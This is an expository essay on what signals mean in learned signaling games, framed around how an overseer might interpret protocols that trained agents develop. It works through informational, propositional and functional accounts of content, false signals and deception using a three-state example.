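# What it means to understand a signal in learned signaling games

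## Signaling games, trained agents and the question of understanding

A signaling game is a simple model of communication between two agents. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and performs an act. The act and the state together determine each agent's payoff. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used such games to explain how signs could acquire conventional meanings without a prior agreement in words. Researchers have since based computer simulations on this model, as Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) show in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*. In these simulations, artificial agents begin without a shared code and develop one while they learn to do a task together, a process called emergent communication. Most of the early work used pairs of neural networks trained from scratch, and *GlossoGen*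 (2026) extends the study to agents built on large language models.

The signals that such agents settle on, and the rules for sending and answering them, make up their protocol. An overseer, a person who watches the signals to know, predict or correct what the agents do, will want to know what the signals mean. It is not obvious what would count as an answer, because nobody gave the signals a meaning and the agents may have no other language in which to explain them.

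### Lewis's game

Lewis's best-known example is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church could see how the British troops were moving, but Paul Revere, who had to raise the alarm, could see only the church tower. The sexton would hang one lantern if the British attacked by land and two if they attacked by sea. Staudacher (2010), in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, describes the case as two contingency plans, one that gives the sexton a number of lanterns for each thing he might observe and one that gives Revere a warning for each number of lanterns. Lewis noticed that he had described the case without mentioning meaning, and concluded that "what has been said must somehow imply that the signals have their meanings". Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, read Lewis as holding that a signal's meaning is just the agents'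 mutual expectations about when the sender will use it and how the receiver will respond.

The two plans are the sender's rule, which maps states to signals, and the receiver's rule, which maps signals to acts. Together they determine an act for every state. A pair of rules is an equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing only its own rule, and a strict equilibrium if any such change would leave that agent worse off. If the receiver performs the best act in every state, the pair is a signaling system.

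The smallest interesting game has two equally likely states, S1 and S2, two signals, M1 and M2, and two acts, A1 and A2. Both agents earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not. Each agent has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs, and Huttegger (2007) tabulates them in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*. Two of the pairs earn 1 in every round, two earn nothing, and the other twelve average 1/2. In one of the two perfect pairs, the sender uses M1 for S1 and M2 for S2, and the receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A2. In the other, both agents reverse these rules. The game doesn't favor either pair, because their payoffs are identical, so M1 can come to stand for either state, depending on which rules the agents happen to have.

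The sender and receiver may also fail to communicate at all. Suppose the sender sends M1 in both states and the receiver performs A1 whatever signal arrives. If only the sender changes and starts to distinguish the states, the receiver still ignores the difference. If only the receiver changes and starts to respond to the signals, it gains nothing because they carry no information about the state. Neither gains by changing alone, so this too is an equilibrium, though not a strict one. Game theorists call it pooling because the sender uses the same signal for different states. In partial pooling, the sender groups some states under one signal but distinguishes others.

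Lewis assumed that his agents were rational and had common knowledge of the game, meaning that each knows how it works, knows that the other knows, and so on. Huttegger, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, doubts that agents could know so much about each other without already being able to communicate. But agents can coordinate with much less knowledge. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) list four processes that can stabilize a pair of rules, which are rational choice, natural selection, trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful agents. Trained agents are an example of trial-and-error learning.

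### Learning a rule that nobody chose

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes trial-and-error learning with urns. In the two-state game, the sender has one urn for each state, each holding one M1 ball and one M2 ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, each holding one A1 ball and one A2 ball. In every round, each agent draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or signal it has just seen, sends the signal or performs the act marked on the ball, and puts the ball back. If the act suits the state, each agent adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If not, the urns stay the same.

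Suppose a coin toss makes the first state S1. The sender draws from its S1 urn, where the two signals are equally likely, and gets M2. The receiver then draws from its M2 urn and gets A1, the right act. The sender's S1 urn now holds two M2 balls and one M1 ball, and the receiver's M2 urn holds two A1 balls and one A2 ball. The next time S1 comes up, the sender will send M2 with probability 2/3, and the receiver will respond to M2 by choosing A1 with the same probability.

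In the second round the coin gives S2. The sender has not added anything to its S2 urn, so M1 and M2 are again equally likely. The receiver would perform the right act, A2, half the time after M1 but only one time in three after M2, because of the ball it added in the first round. Suppose that the sender draws M1, the receiver draws A2, and both add a ball. In either state the pair now succeeds with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, up from 1/2 at the start. The urns are now weighted toward the signaling system in which M2 goes with S1 and M1 with S2. If the sender had drawn M1 in the first round and the receiver had still drawn A1, the urns would have been weighted toward the other system. Neither agent ever compared the two systems or represented the game as a game.

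Skyrms cites a proof that, in this two-state game, the process ends in a signaling system with probability one. This result does not hold for every game. When one state is much more probable than the other, simulated populations that evolve by natural selection often end up pooling, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. An agent that always performs the act suited to the common state already does well, which makes it harder for signaling to emerge.

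Neural networks can learn a protocol in much the same way. A sender network uses its input to assign a probability to each available signal, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The receiver network acts, and a reward follows. A training rule then adjusts the connection strengths in both networks to make choices that led to high reward more probable. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) applies a standard rule of this kind, REINFORCE, to a speaker that names a color and a listener that must pick it out; the reward increases with the probability the listener gives to the right color. Unlike an urn, which serves a single state or signal, a network uses the same connections for all its inputs, so success in one state also changes what it sends in similar states.

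The speaker in that experiment starts with color words it has already learned. In Capone (2026), *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, no symbol has any meaning at first. A speaker network sees a few worked examples of a transformation of colored grids and emits eight symbols from an alphabet of thirty-two. A second network, the executor, receives the symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the transformation without having seen the examples. The speaker learned only from reward for the executor's success. On three-step transformations that were new to both networks, the pair got the whole output grid right in 15.8% of trials. The same networks reached only 19.2% when the speaker could pass on unrestricted lists of numbers instead of symbols. The executor's success depended on the content of the message, since it almost never produced a correct grid when Capone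 gave it a message from a different trial.

When Capone mixed simple and complex transformations from the start of training, the speaker that learned from reward again drifted toward pooling, sending one message for everything, and success on the new transformations fell to 2.3%. As in the two-state game, once the messages carry no information, the executor learns to ignore them, and then no change in the messages earns a reward. Starting with the simple transformations prevented this, and so did adding a term to the speaker's training that favored messages that varied with what the speaker saw.

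### A game with three states and two signals

The rest of the discussion returns again and again to one game, which Shea and colleagues call a bottleneck because it has fewer signals than states. There are three equally likely states, two signals and three acts. Sender and receiver always receive the same payoff:

| State | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

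The sender uses M1 in S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. The receiver answers M1 with A1 and M2 with A3. The agents therefore earn 7 in S1, 4 in S2 and 10 in S3, an average of 7.

This is a strict equilibrium because any change by one agent alone lowers that agent's payoff. With the receiver's rule fixed, sending M2 in S1 leads to A3 and lowers the payoff from 7 to 2. The same switch in S2 lowers it from 4 to 0, and sending M1 in S3 lowers it from 10 to 0. With the sender's rule fixed, the state is S1 or S2 with equal probability when M1 arrives, so A1 earns 5.5 on average, compared with 3 for A2 and 1 for A3. When M2 arrives, the state is S3, where A3 is the best act.

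This pair of rules is not a signaling system, because the receiver never performs A2, the best act in S2, worth 6. Still, no pair of rules could do better. With two signals, the receiver can perform at most two different acts unless it chooses at random. If the sender instead grouped S2 with S3, or S1 with S3, the agents would average at most 6, and they would get no more than 4 by ignoring the signals. As in the two-state game, the agents could swap M1 and M2 throughout and earn the same payoff.

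An observer who recorded states and signals for a while would have no difficulty compiling a decoding table, a list that pairs each signal with an expression in a language the observer already has:

| Signal | Decoding |
|---|---|
| M1 | "The state is S1 or S2" |
| M2 | "The state is S3" |

The table fits every round the agents will play under these rules. A list of the receiver's acts, with "perform A1" beside M1 and "perform A3" beside M2, would fit just as well.

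### Three questions about one signal

It is easy to run together what M1 means, whether the agents understand it, and whether an overseer does.

There are four main accounts of what a signal means. In the informational account, the content of M1 is how it changes the probabilities of the states or of the receiver's acts. Skyrms writes this as a list of numbers, one for each state or act. In the functional account of Shea and colleagues, the content is the states whose presence, when the sender sends M1 and the receiver acts on it, helps to keep both agents using it as they do. For the philosopher Paul Grice, to whose work Lewis related his own, a sender means something by a signal if the sender intends it to affect the receiver by getting the receiver to recognize that intention. The fourth account explains meaning by the signal's use and its inferential role, which consists of what one may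 infer it from, what follows from it, and what it rules out.

Success in the game does not show whether the agents understand M1. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents play a signaling game from separate environments, so that the sender never saw what the receiver did and neither knew in advance which acts would be rewarded. The agents always reached the highest possible reward. Yet in some pairs the sender, on receiving its own signal, would have chosen a different act from the one the receiver chose, and these pairs failed to coordinate with a newcomer. In groups of at least three where every agent interacted with every other, the agents came to interpret signals the same way. This test of understanding requires agents that take both roles, so it can't be applied to the three-state game, where the sender never acts and has no response to compare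 with the receiver's.

In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) finds a different gap between performance and understanding. For example, one sender might signal whether a professor will wear a dress or a suit, and another whether the outfit will be red or blue. A standard urn learner keeps a separate urn for each combination of the two signals and can learn the right act for all four. If one signal then goes missing, the learner cannot use the other, although "red" alone would rule out half the possibilities. To fix this, Freeborn proposes a receiver that learns from each signal separately.

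The overseer has no payoff in the game and neither sends nor answers signals. Work on emergent communication has mostly aimed at better performance, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes the interpretability of the resulting languages as a notable gap. For real protocols, even the decoding table can be hard to get. Capone also trained speakers on 239 families of grid puzzles and tried to recover the family from the message alone. For speakers that had learned from the executor's error signal, which carries more detail than a bare reward, looking up the exact message identified the family in 22% of cases, and finding the most similar known message raised this to 42%. For speakers that had learned from reward, both methods identified the family in 9% of cases, because those speakers used only about fifty messages for all 239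 families. In the three-state game, the table is short and correct, but the question remains whether an overseer who has it understands M1.

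## How a signal changes probabilities: informational content

In the three-state game, each state has a probability of 1/3 before the sender sends a signal. After M1 is sent, S1 and S2 each have a probability of 1/2 and S3 has a probability of zero. On the informational account, this change is the content of M1. Calculating it requires knowing how often each state occurs and which rules the agents follow, but not what they want, believe or intend. The account therefore applies to bacteria and neural networks as easily as to people. Its mathematics has become standard in research on signaling games. For example, *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix, 2025) uses it to argue that syntax alone cannot make signals compositional, that is, cannot make the content of a complex signal depend on the contents of its parts.

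### The content vector

To measure this change, Skyrms takes the probability of each state given the signal, divides it by the probability the state had beforehand, and takes the logarithm of this ratio to base 2:

log₂ [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. The signal's informational content is the vector, or list, of these results, one for each state.

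For M1, the entries for S1 and S2 are both log₂((1/2)/(1/3)) = log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585. The ratio for S3 is zero, which has no logarithm, but the logarithm falls without limit as the ratio approaches zero, so Skyrms writes the entry as minus infinity. M2 makes S3 certain, which triples its probability, so M2's entry for S3 is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585.

| Signal | S1 | S2 | S3 | Quantity of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
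| M1 | 0.585 | 0.585 | −∞ | 0.585 bits |
| M2 | −∞ | −∞ | 1.585 | 1.585 bits |

The last column measures how far the signal moves the probabilities overall. It averages the entries, weighting each by the probability of its state given the signal. For M1 this is 1/2 × 0.585 + 1/2 × 0.585, and S3 adds nothing because its weight is zero. M2 carries more information because it leaves no doubt about the state.

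The sender uses M1 in two rounds out of three and M2 in the third, so its signals carry an average of 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.918 bits. This average is the mutual information between the signals and the states. To identify the state every time, the signals would have to carry an average of 1.585 bits. They fall 0.667 bits short because, in two rounds out of three, the receiver gets M1 and still has one bit of uncertainty about whether the state is S1 or S2.

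These quantities do not determine what a signal means, because only the vector shows which states the signal makes more probable. If the sender used M1 for S2 and S3 instead, M1 would still carry 0.585 bits, but its vector would be (−∞, 0.585, 0.585). All three ways of grouping two states under one signal give the same average of 0.918 bits, even though the agents can earn 7 with one grouping and no more than 6 with the others.

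Even the vector leaves out the probabilities of the states after the signal, which the receiver needs to choose an act. Suppose that, before the signal, S1 had a probability of 1/15, S2 of 9/15 and S3 of 5/15. M1 would still multiply the probabilities of S1 and S2 by 1.5 and reduce that of S3 to zero, so its vector would not change. But S2 would have a probability of 0.9 given M1. A2 would then earn 5.4 on average and A1 4.3, so the receiver should switch to A2.

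Godfrey-Smith prefers a vector that lists the probabilities of the states given the signal, because these should guide the receiver's choice. For M1 this vector is (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the original game and (0.1, 0.9, 0) in the altered one. Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, compares the two proposals using a weather forecast. If someone already knows that tomorrow will be sunny, a forecast of sun carries no information on Skyrms's definition, because it changes no probabilities, but it still has content on Godfrey-Smith's. Artiga sees no need to choose between them. Skyrms's vector shows how much someone learns from a signal, while Godfrey-Smith's shows what the signal indicates regardless of what they already knew.

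### Information about states and information about acts

A signal also changes the probabilities of the receiver's acts, and the same formula works with acts in place of states. Before any signal, A1 has a probability of 2/3 and A3 of 1/3. After M1, A1 is certain, so its entry is 0.585 and the entry for A3 is minus infinity. A2 has no entry because the receiver never performs it, which would make the ratio zero divided by zero. M1 therefore carries 0.585 bits about the acts, the same amount as about the states, even though it leaves two states possible and only one act.

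Signals can also carry different amounts of information about the states and the acts. If the receiver performed A1 whatever signal arrived, the signals would still carry 0.918 bits about the states but nothing about the acts. If the sender chose its signals at random and the receiver kept its rule, the signals would carry information about the acts but none about the states.

Agents can also fail when their signals carry plenty of both kinds of information. If the receiver swaps its responses, answering M1 with A3 and M2 with A1, all the quantities stay the same, but the agents now earn 2 in S1 and nothing in S2 or S3. Skyrms noticed that agents could miscoordinate in this way and concluded that transmitting information requires more than a signal that contains it. He counts transmission as perfect if the receiver acts just as it would if it knew the state directly. Even the original rules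 of the three-state game fail this test in S2, where a receiver that knew the state would perform A2.

A signal can carry information about the receiver's act without influencing it. That information may be enough for an overseer who only wants to predict the receiver. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville imagine a simple organism in which a sender puts the same signal on two channels, only one of which reaches the receiver. Both channels carry the same amount of information about the act, and once an observer has read one, the other adds nothing, so Skyrms's measure cannot distinguish them. A predator could exploit the organism by watching either channel.

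The same would be true of a log file into which a trained sender copied its signals. An overseer could predict the receiver's next act from the log but could not change that act by editing it. Calcott and colleagues therefore propose a separate, causal measure of how much a signal controls an act. The difference between prediction and control matters to an overseer who wants to correct the agents as well as predict them.

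### From a vector to a proposition

A proposition is a more familiar candidate for a signal's meaning than a list of logarithms. It can be true or false, and philosophers often treat it as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Skyrms obtains a proposition from the vector by collecting every state whose entry is not minus infinity. For M1 these states are S1 and S2, so its propositional content is "the state is S1 or S2". The content of M2 is "the state is S3". These are the entries in the decoding table.

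Propositional content is therefore the special case of informational content in which a signal rules out at least one state. Many signals change the probabilities of states without ruling any out. Suppose a signal raises the probability of one of two equally likely states from 1/2 to 9/10. Its vector is (0.848, −2.322) and it carries 0.531 bits, but it has no propositional content because both states remain possible.

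Trained agents may rarely meet this condition. A sender network that samples its signals usually gives every signal at least a small probability in every state, in which case no signal rules out any state. Even if a sender follows its rule without exception, an overseer cannot establish this from a record of its behavior. If one M1 in a hundred came from S3, a record of 300 M1s would still contain none from S3 about 5 percent of the time.

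### The problem of error

If signals have propositional content, it should be possible for them to be false. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and they occasionally give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. It is natural to say that the call still means a leopard is nearby, and so is false on these occasions.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that no signal can be false on Skyrms's account. A false signal is one sent in a state that its content rules out. For Skyrms, a signal rules out a state only if it reduces the probability of that state to zero. Because he identifies these probabilities with frequencies, this means that the sender never sends the signal in that state.

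Suppose the sender in the three-state game mistakenly sends M1 in one-tenth of the rounds in which the state is S3. The receiver then performs A1, and both agents earn nothing. An overseer with the decoding table would call these signals false. S3 now has a probability of 1/21 given M1, and the vector for M1 becomes (0.515, 0.515, −2.807). M1 still carries 0.356 bits, and A1 is still the receiver's best response. But M1 no longer rules out any state, so it has lost its propositional content. On Skyrms's account, the mistakes make M1 less informative, but not false.

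Birch rejects the obvious repair, which is to count a state as ruled out if its probability falls below some small threshold, such as 1 percent. His reasons come from the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose earlier theory of information faced the same problem. Dretske wanted a signal that carries two pieces of information also to carry their conjunction. With a threshold this can fail, because if each of two claims has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 2 percent. Dretske also wanted information to survive a chain of signals. If one signal shows that a second was sent, and the second shows that there is a fire, the first should show that there is a fire. With a threshold this can fail too, because small chances of error add up along the chain.

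Another response is to accept that the vector describes only what Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, which cannot be false. Isaac (2018) defends a vector of this kind as an adequate theory of natural meaning. Skyrms cannot give this response, because he rejects Grice's contrast between natural and non-natural meaning and holds that "all meaning is natural meaning".

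### Birch's nearest separating equilibrium

Birch keeps Skyrms's method of getting a signal's propositional content from a vector, but he uses the vector of information the signal would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to what the agents actually do. He calls an equilibrium separating if the sender uses a different signal for every state. A signal can be false on this account, because the sender may actually use it in a state where the sender would never use it at that equilibrium.

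If the agents are already at a separating equilibrium, that one counts as the nearest. If the game has separating equilibria but the agents have not reached one, the nearest is roughly the one they could reach with the smallest change in behavior. If the game has none, Birch looks for the smallest change to the game itself that would create one.

His example is the Philip Sidney game, which biologists use to study honest signaling between relatives. It is named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded soldier while he himself was dying. The sender is either needy or healthy and can signal to a donor who has water. The water is worth *a* to a needy sender and a smaller amount, *b*, to a healthy one. Signaling reduces the sender's payoff by *c*, giving up the water reduces the donor's by *d*, and *r* measures how closely they are related. Because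 the donor's loss also matters to the sender, in proportion to *r*, a healthy sender gains from signaling to get the water only if *b* is greater than *c* + *rd*.

When *c* + *rd* lies between *b* and *a*, there is a separating equilibrium in which only needy senders signal and the donor gives water only in response. When the cost of signaling is too low for this, there can be a hybrid equilibrium in which all needy senders and some healthy ones signal, and the donor responds to only some of the signals. The signal then rules out neither condition, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. But a rise in the cost of signaling would restore the separating equilibrium, and the signal would then rule out a healthy sender. Birch concludes that the signal means the sender is needy, and that it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

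The three-state game is harder for this account. Two signals cannot separate three states, so a separating equilibrium would require changing the game, most obviously by adding a third signal, M3. The sender could then keep M1 for S1 and use M3 for S2, or swap the two signals. Either way, the receiver could perform the best act in every state and the average payoff would rise from 7 to 7.67, but M1 would mean S1 in the first case and S2 in the second.

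Birch discusses a larger game of the same kind, with 100 states and 99 signals. Ninety-eight signals each indicate one state, and the last indicates that the state is one of the remaining two. He concedes that adding a signal would not settle which separating equilibrium was nearest, and that denying the signals propositional content for this reason seems too strict.

In the three-state game, the payoffs might break the tie. The receiver already answers M1 with A1, the best act in S1. For M3 to take over S2, the receiver would only have to learn to answer M3 with A2. For M3 to take over S1, the receiver would also have to change its response to M1. The agents also have more to gain from a new signal in S2, where they earn 4 and could earn 6, than in S1, where they already earn the maximum. So they would most easily reach the separating equilibrium in which M1 means S1. But if M1 already means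 S1, it is false whenever the sender uses it in S2, which is half of the times it is sent. It is odd for a signal to be false so often between two agents who are using the best rules that two signals allow.

One could avoid this by merging S1 and S2 into a single state, as Birch suggests for states that no signal distinguishes. M1 would then mean exactly what the decoding table lists for it. But S1 and S2 require different acts, which is a good reason to keep them apart, and Birch admits that he has no general rule for dividing up states.

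### Content from common interest

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object to Birch's account even for games that have a separating equilibrium. They describe a game with three equally likely states, three signals and one right act for each state. The sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 it chooses at random, sending signal 2 with probability 0.49 and signal 3 with probability 0.51. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 slightly more often than with act 2, and always responds to signals 2 and 3 with act 3.

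The separating equilibrium that requires the least change is the one where signal 2 switches to state 2. On Birch's account, signal 2 therefore means state 2, although the sender never uses it in state 2 and often uses it in state 3. Skyrms and Barrett point out that the closest equilibrium need not be close to the actual behavior.

Skyrms and Barrett propose taking a signal's content from how agents use it when they have a common interest. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. If all uses of the flash counted equally, its content would be something like "receptive *Photinus* female or hungry *Photuris*", and the flash would always be true. Skyrms and Barrett count only the encounters in which both fireflies benefit from meeting. In those encounters, the flash comes from a receptive *Photinus* female,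 so that is what it means, and the predator's flash is false. Likewise, the meaning of "wolf" doesn't depend on how often the boy in the fable cries it falsely.

The proposal also allows for occasional mistakes among cooperating agents. If the agents are close to an equilibrium, a signal has the content it would have at that equilibrium. In the three-state game, sender and receiver always have the same interests, so M1 means "S1 or S2", as in the decoding table, and a rare M1 sent in S3 would be false.

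Skyrms and Barrett also simulated how an agent could learn to lie, basing the model on capuchin monkeys. These monkeys sometimes give an alarm call when there is no predator, so that a more dominant monkey flees and leaves its food behind. In the model, a sender and receiver first used urns to learn to signal whether a predator was present. The sender could then also learn when to give a false alarm. A predator was present in half the rounds, and the sender could safely lie in half of the others. It typically learned to lie in those rounds, while the signals kept working for both agents in the rest.

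Suppose the sender lies at every safe chance and is otherwise honest. A third of its alarms are then false, and the information in an alarm falls from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. On Skyrms and Barrett's account, the alarm still means that there is a predator. But in their simulations, the meanings eventually broke down if chances to lie came up in significantly more than a quarter of rounds.

This account gives the expected answer for M1, but it makes some errors impossible. As on Birch's account at a separating equilibrium, agents who have a common interest and are exactly at an equilibrium cannot send a false signal. Artiga asks, "why should common interest preclude error?" Suppose that the sender in the three-state game sees the state through a faulty camera, which shows S2 in one-tenth of the rounds when the state is S3. The sender still does best to send M1 whenever the camera shows S2,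 and the receiver to answer with A1. The agents are at an equilibrium and have the same interests, yet the sender sometimes sends M1 in S3. If M1 gets its content from this equilibrium, it rules out no state, so the camera's mistakes never make it false.

Skyrms and Barrett exclude such cases by assuming that the sender always observes the state. An overseer of trained agents could not safely assume this. Taking the content of M1 from a similar game in which the camera works would bring back Birch's problem of deciding which other game is the right one. Skyrms and Barrett also accept that their account gives no answer when its conditions fail, for instance when the agents never have a common interest.

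Other philosophers have looked for a different basis for false content. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis argue that earlier accounts misclassify some signals as deceptive or not deceptive. They propose another account of propositional content to explain how mimicry misleads a receiver even though the receiver learns only something true, that it has met either the real thing or a mimic. Artiga, Birch and Martínez report in *The Meaning of Biological Signals* that Godfrey-Smith rejects both Birch's proposal and Skyrms and Barrett's in favor of functional content, which depends on what keeps a signal in use.

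Artiga doubts that meaning is any kind of information. He compares these models to a machine that Bill Phillips built to model the British economy, in which water flowed between tanks representing income, savings and so on. The machine was useful for explanation and prediction, but it would be absurd to conclude that money is water. A content vector might likewise help a researcher track what a signal means without being its meaning. This seems a reasonable way to treat M1, since its vector correctly describes the agents' behavior whether or not it also determines what would make M1 false.

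### What it would take to understand M1

On Skyrms's account, someone who understands M1 knows how it changes the probabilities of the states and of the receiver's acts. The decoding table is not quite enough, because its entry "S1 or S2" doesn't give the probability of each state. But someone who also knows how often the states occur can calculate the vector for the states, and can then use the list of the receiver's responses to calculate the vector for the acts.

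One could test this understanding by changing how often the states occur. If S1, S2 and S3 had probabilities of 1/15, 9/15 and 5/15, a person who understood M1 should say that S2 has a probability of 0.9 when M1 arrives. If the receiver had not yet adjusted its rule, the person should still predict A1. The person could get both answers right without knowing the payoffs, and so without knowing that A2 would now be the better act.

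Suppose an overseer sees the sender use M1 in S3 for the first time. From the frequencies alone, the overseer could conclude only that M1 is less informative than it had seemed, not that the sender made a mistake. To call the signal false on Birch's account or on Skyrms and Barrett's, the overseer would also need to know which pairs of rules are equilibria, which depends on what each agent gains or loses in every state.

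## What keeps a signal in use: functional content

Shea and colleagues propose functional content as an addition to informational content, with a different purpose. They define it as the states that help to keep a signal in use, so it depends on how well the agents do. In contrast, a signal can carry as much information between agents who do badly as between agents who do well.

### Calculating functional content

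The definition applies only when the agents are at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains and the receiver responds differently to the signal than to at least one other signal. If the receiver in the three-state game swapped its two responses, the agents would no longer be at an equilibrium, and the signals would lose their functional content but keep all their information. No signal has functional content in a pooling equilibrium, because the receiver does the same thing whichever signal it gets.

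When both conditions hold, the calculation starts with a baseline, the average payoff each agent would get if the receiver ignored the signals and always performed its best act overall. In the three-state game, a receiver that always performed A1 would earn an average of (7 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 3.67, and one that always performed A2 would earn the same. Always performing A3 would earn it (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4, which is the baseline.

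The next step is to find the gain over the baseline in each state where the sender uses the signal. The receiver answers M1 with A1, which earns 7 in S1 and 4 in S2, so the gain is 3 in S1 and 0 in S2. A state counts only if both agents earn more than their baselines, and if their gains differ, the calculation uses the smaller one.

Each gain is then multiplied by the probability of the state given the signal:

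x(state) = P(state given signal) × gain(state)

For M1, this gives 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 for S1 and zero for the other states. Dividing each result by their total makes the entries add up to one, so the functional content of M1 is (1, 0, 0), or simply S1. For comparison, the table also gives informational content, which is the probabilities of the states after the signal.

| Signal | Kind of content | S1 | S2 | S3 | In words |
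|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Informational | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | "S1 or S2" |
| M1 | Functional | 1 | 0 | 0 | "S1" |
| M2 | Both kinds | 0 | 0 | 1 | "S3" |

The functional entries are shares of the gain, not probabilities. If A1 earned 5 in S2 instead of 4, the baseline would still be 4 and the gain from M1 in S2 would be 1. M1's functional content would then be (0.75, 0.25, 0), although S1 and S2 would remain equally probable after M1.

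The receiver's rule can also change the functional content while the sender's rule stays the same. One example is a game with three equally likely states, three signals and one right act for each state, in which the sender uses M1 for both S1 and S2. If the receiver answers M1 with A1 half the time and A2 half the time, the functional content of M1 is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the receiver chooses A1 60 percent of the time, the content is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and if it chooses A1 at least two-thirds of the time, the content is S1 alone.

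### Which entry belongs in the decoding table

The decoding table lists "The state is S1 or S2" beside M1, while the functional account suggests "The state is S1". An overseer who used the functional entry to find out the state would be wrong half the time that M1 arrived, so the table's original entry is better for that purpose.

The functional entry better explains why the receiver answers M1 with A1. If S1 stopped occurring, the sender would use M1 only in S2, where A2 earns the receiver 6 and A1 earns it 4, so the receiver would gain by switching to A2. If S2 stopped occurring instead, A1 would still be the best response to M1. The receiver's rule therefore depends on S1 and persists despite S2. The formula does not count S2's effect on the sender, which keeps using M1 in S2 because M1 earns it 4 there and M2 would earn it nothing.

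Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss a case with the same structure. An animal's senses cannot distinguish nutritious flies from harmless specks, so the informational content of the signal is "fly or speck", but the animal's response succeeds only if there is a fly. They think it is a mistake to ask which of these is the signal's real meaning, because each is a genuine relation between the signal and the world.

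This seems right for M1, and a decoding table could have a column for each kind of content. The difference between the columns would point the overseer to S2, where the receiver performs its second-best act and the agents would benefit most from a third signal.

### False signals, deception and withholding

Functional content allows a signal to be false, because a sender can use it in a state that does not help keep it in use. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which males signal their quality to females. Mating gives any male a payoff of 2, and gives a female 2 if the male is of high quality and 0 if he is of low quality. Not mating gives each of them 1. Sending the signal M1 reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2, while sending M2 reduces neither.

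At one equilibrium of this game, high-quality males always send M1, and low-quality males send it just often enough that half of all M1s come from them. Females accept half of the males who send M1 and reject all who send M2. The informational content of M1 is (0.5, 0.5). M1 rules out neither kind of male, so on Skyrms's account it has no propositional content and cannot be false.

To find the functional content of M1, we compare payoffs when it is sent with payoffs without signals. Low-quality males send M1 only some of the time but still produce half of the M1s, so they must outnumber high-quality males. Without signals, a female would therefore do best never to mate, and both sexes would earn 1. When a high-quality male sends M1, the female averages 1.5 and the male averages 1.25 after the deduction for signaling. When a low-quality male sends it, the female averages 0.5. Both sexes earn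 more than 1 only when the male is of high quality, so M1 means that he is, and it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

If a female then mates with a low-quality male, she earns nothing instead of 1, while he earns 1.5 after the cost of the signal. Shea and colleagues call this deception because a false signal has led the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms her. If she refuses him, he has only attempted to deceive her. The account also gives the expected answer for the predatory fireflies. Skyrms and Barrett calculate that the predator gains from the mating flash but the male it attracts does not. The flash therefore still means that a receptive female of his own genus is present.

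A sender can also exploit its private knowledge without sending anything false. In another of Shea and colleagues' games, the receiver would earn 10 if it could distinguish S1 from S2 and choose the right act for each, but the sender would then earn only 2. The sender therefore uses one signal for both states, and the receiver responds with an act that earns 8 for itself and 10 for the sender in either state. Skyrms calls this deception, partly because the signal raises the probability of a state other than the actual one. Shea and colleagues call it withholding. Both agents earn more than their baselines in both states, so the signal means "S1 or S2" and is true whenever the sender uses it. Martínez similarly objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's theory counts some perfectly cooperative ways of managing a limited channel as deceptive.

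By Shea and colleagues' own calculation, M1 in the three-state game means S1, so it is false whenever the sender uses it in S2, although they present the mating game as their first case involving false content. Birch's account led to the same odd result by different reasoning. Nobody is deceived, because the receiver earns 4 in S2, no less than its baseline. But an overseer who treated every functionally false signal as a warning would object to half of all M1s. To identify deception, the overseer would also have to check who benefits and who loses.

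### Functions and their history

The notion of functional content belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning by the functions that signals and their users have acquired. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one of the most influential versions. On her account, a signal means the condition under which the receiver's response brought the benefits that led to that response being selected. Responding to the snake call has helped vervet monkeys when there was a snake, so the call means "snake" even if most calls are false alarms. William Harms applied this idea to signaling games and argued that any pair of sending and receiving dispositions that evolution or learning has stabilized carries a primitive kind of content. Shea and colleagues add a measure of how much each state contributes to keeping a signal in use.

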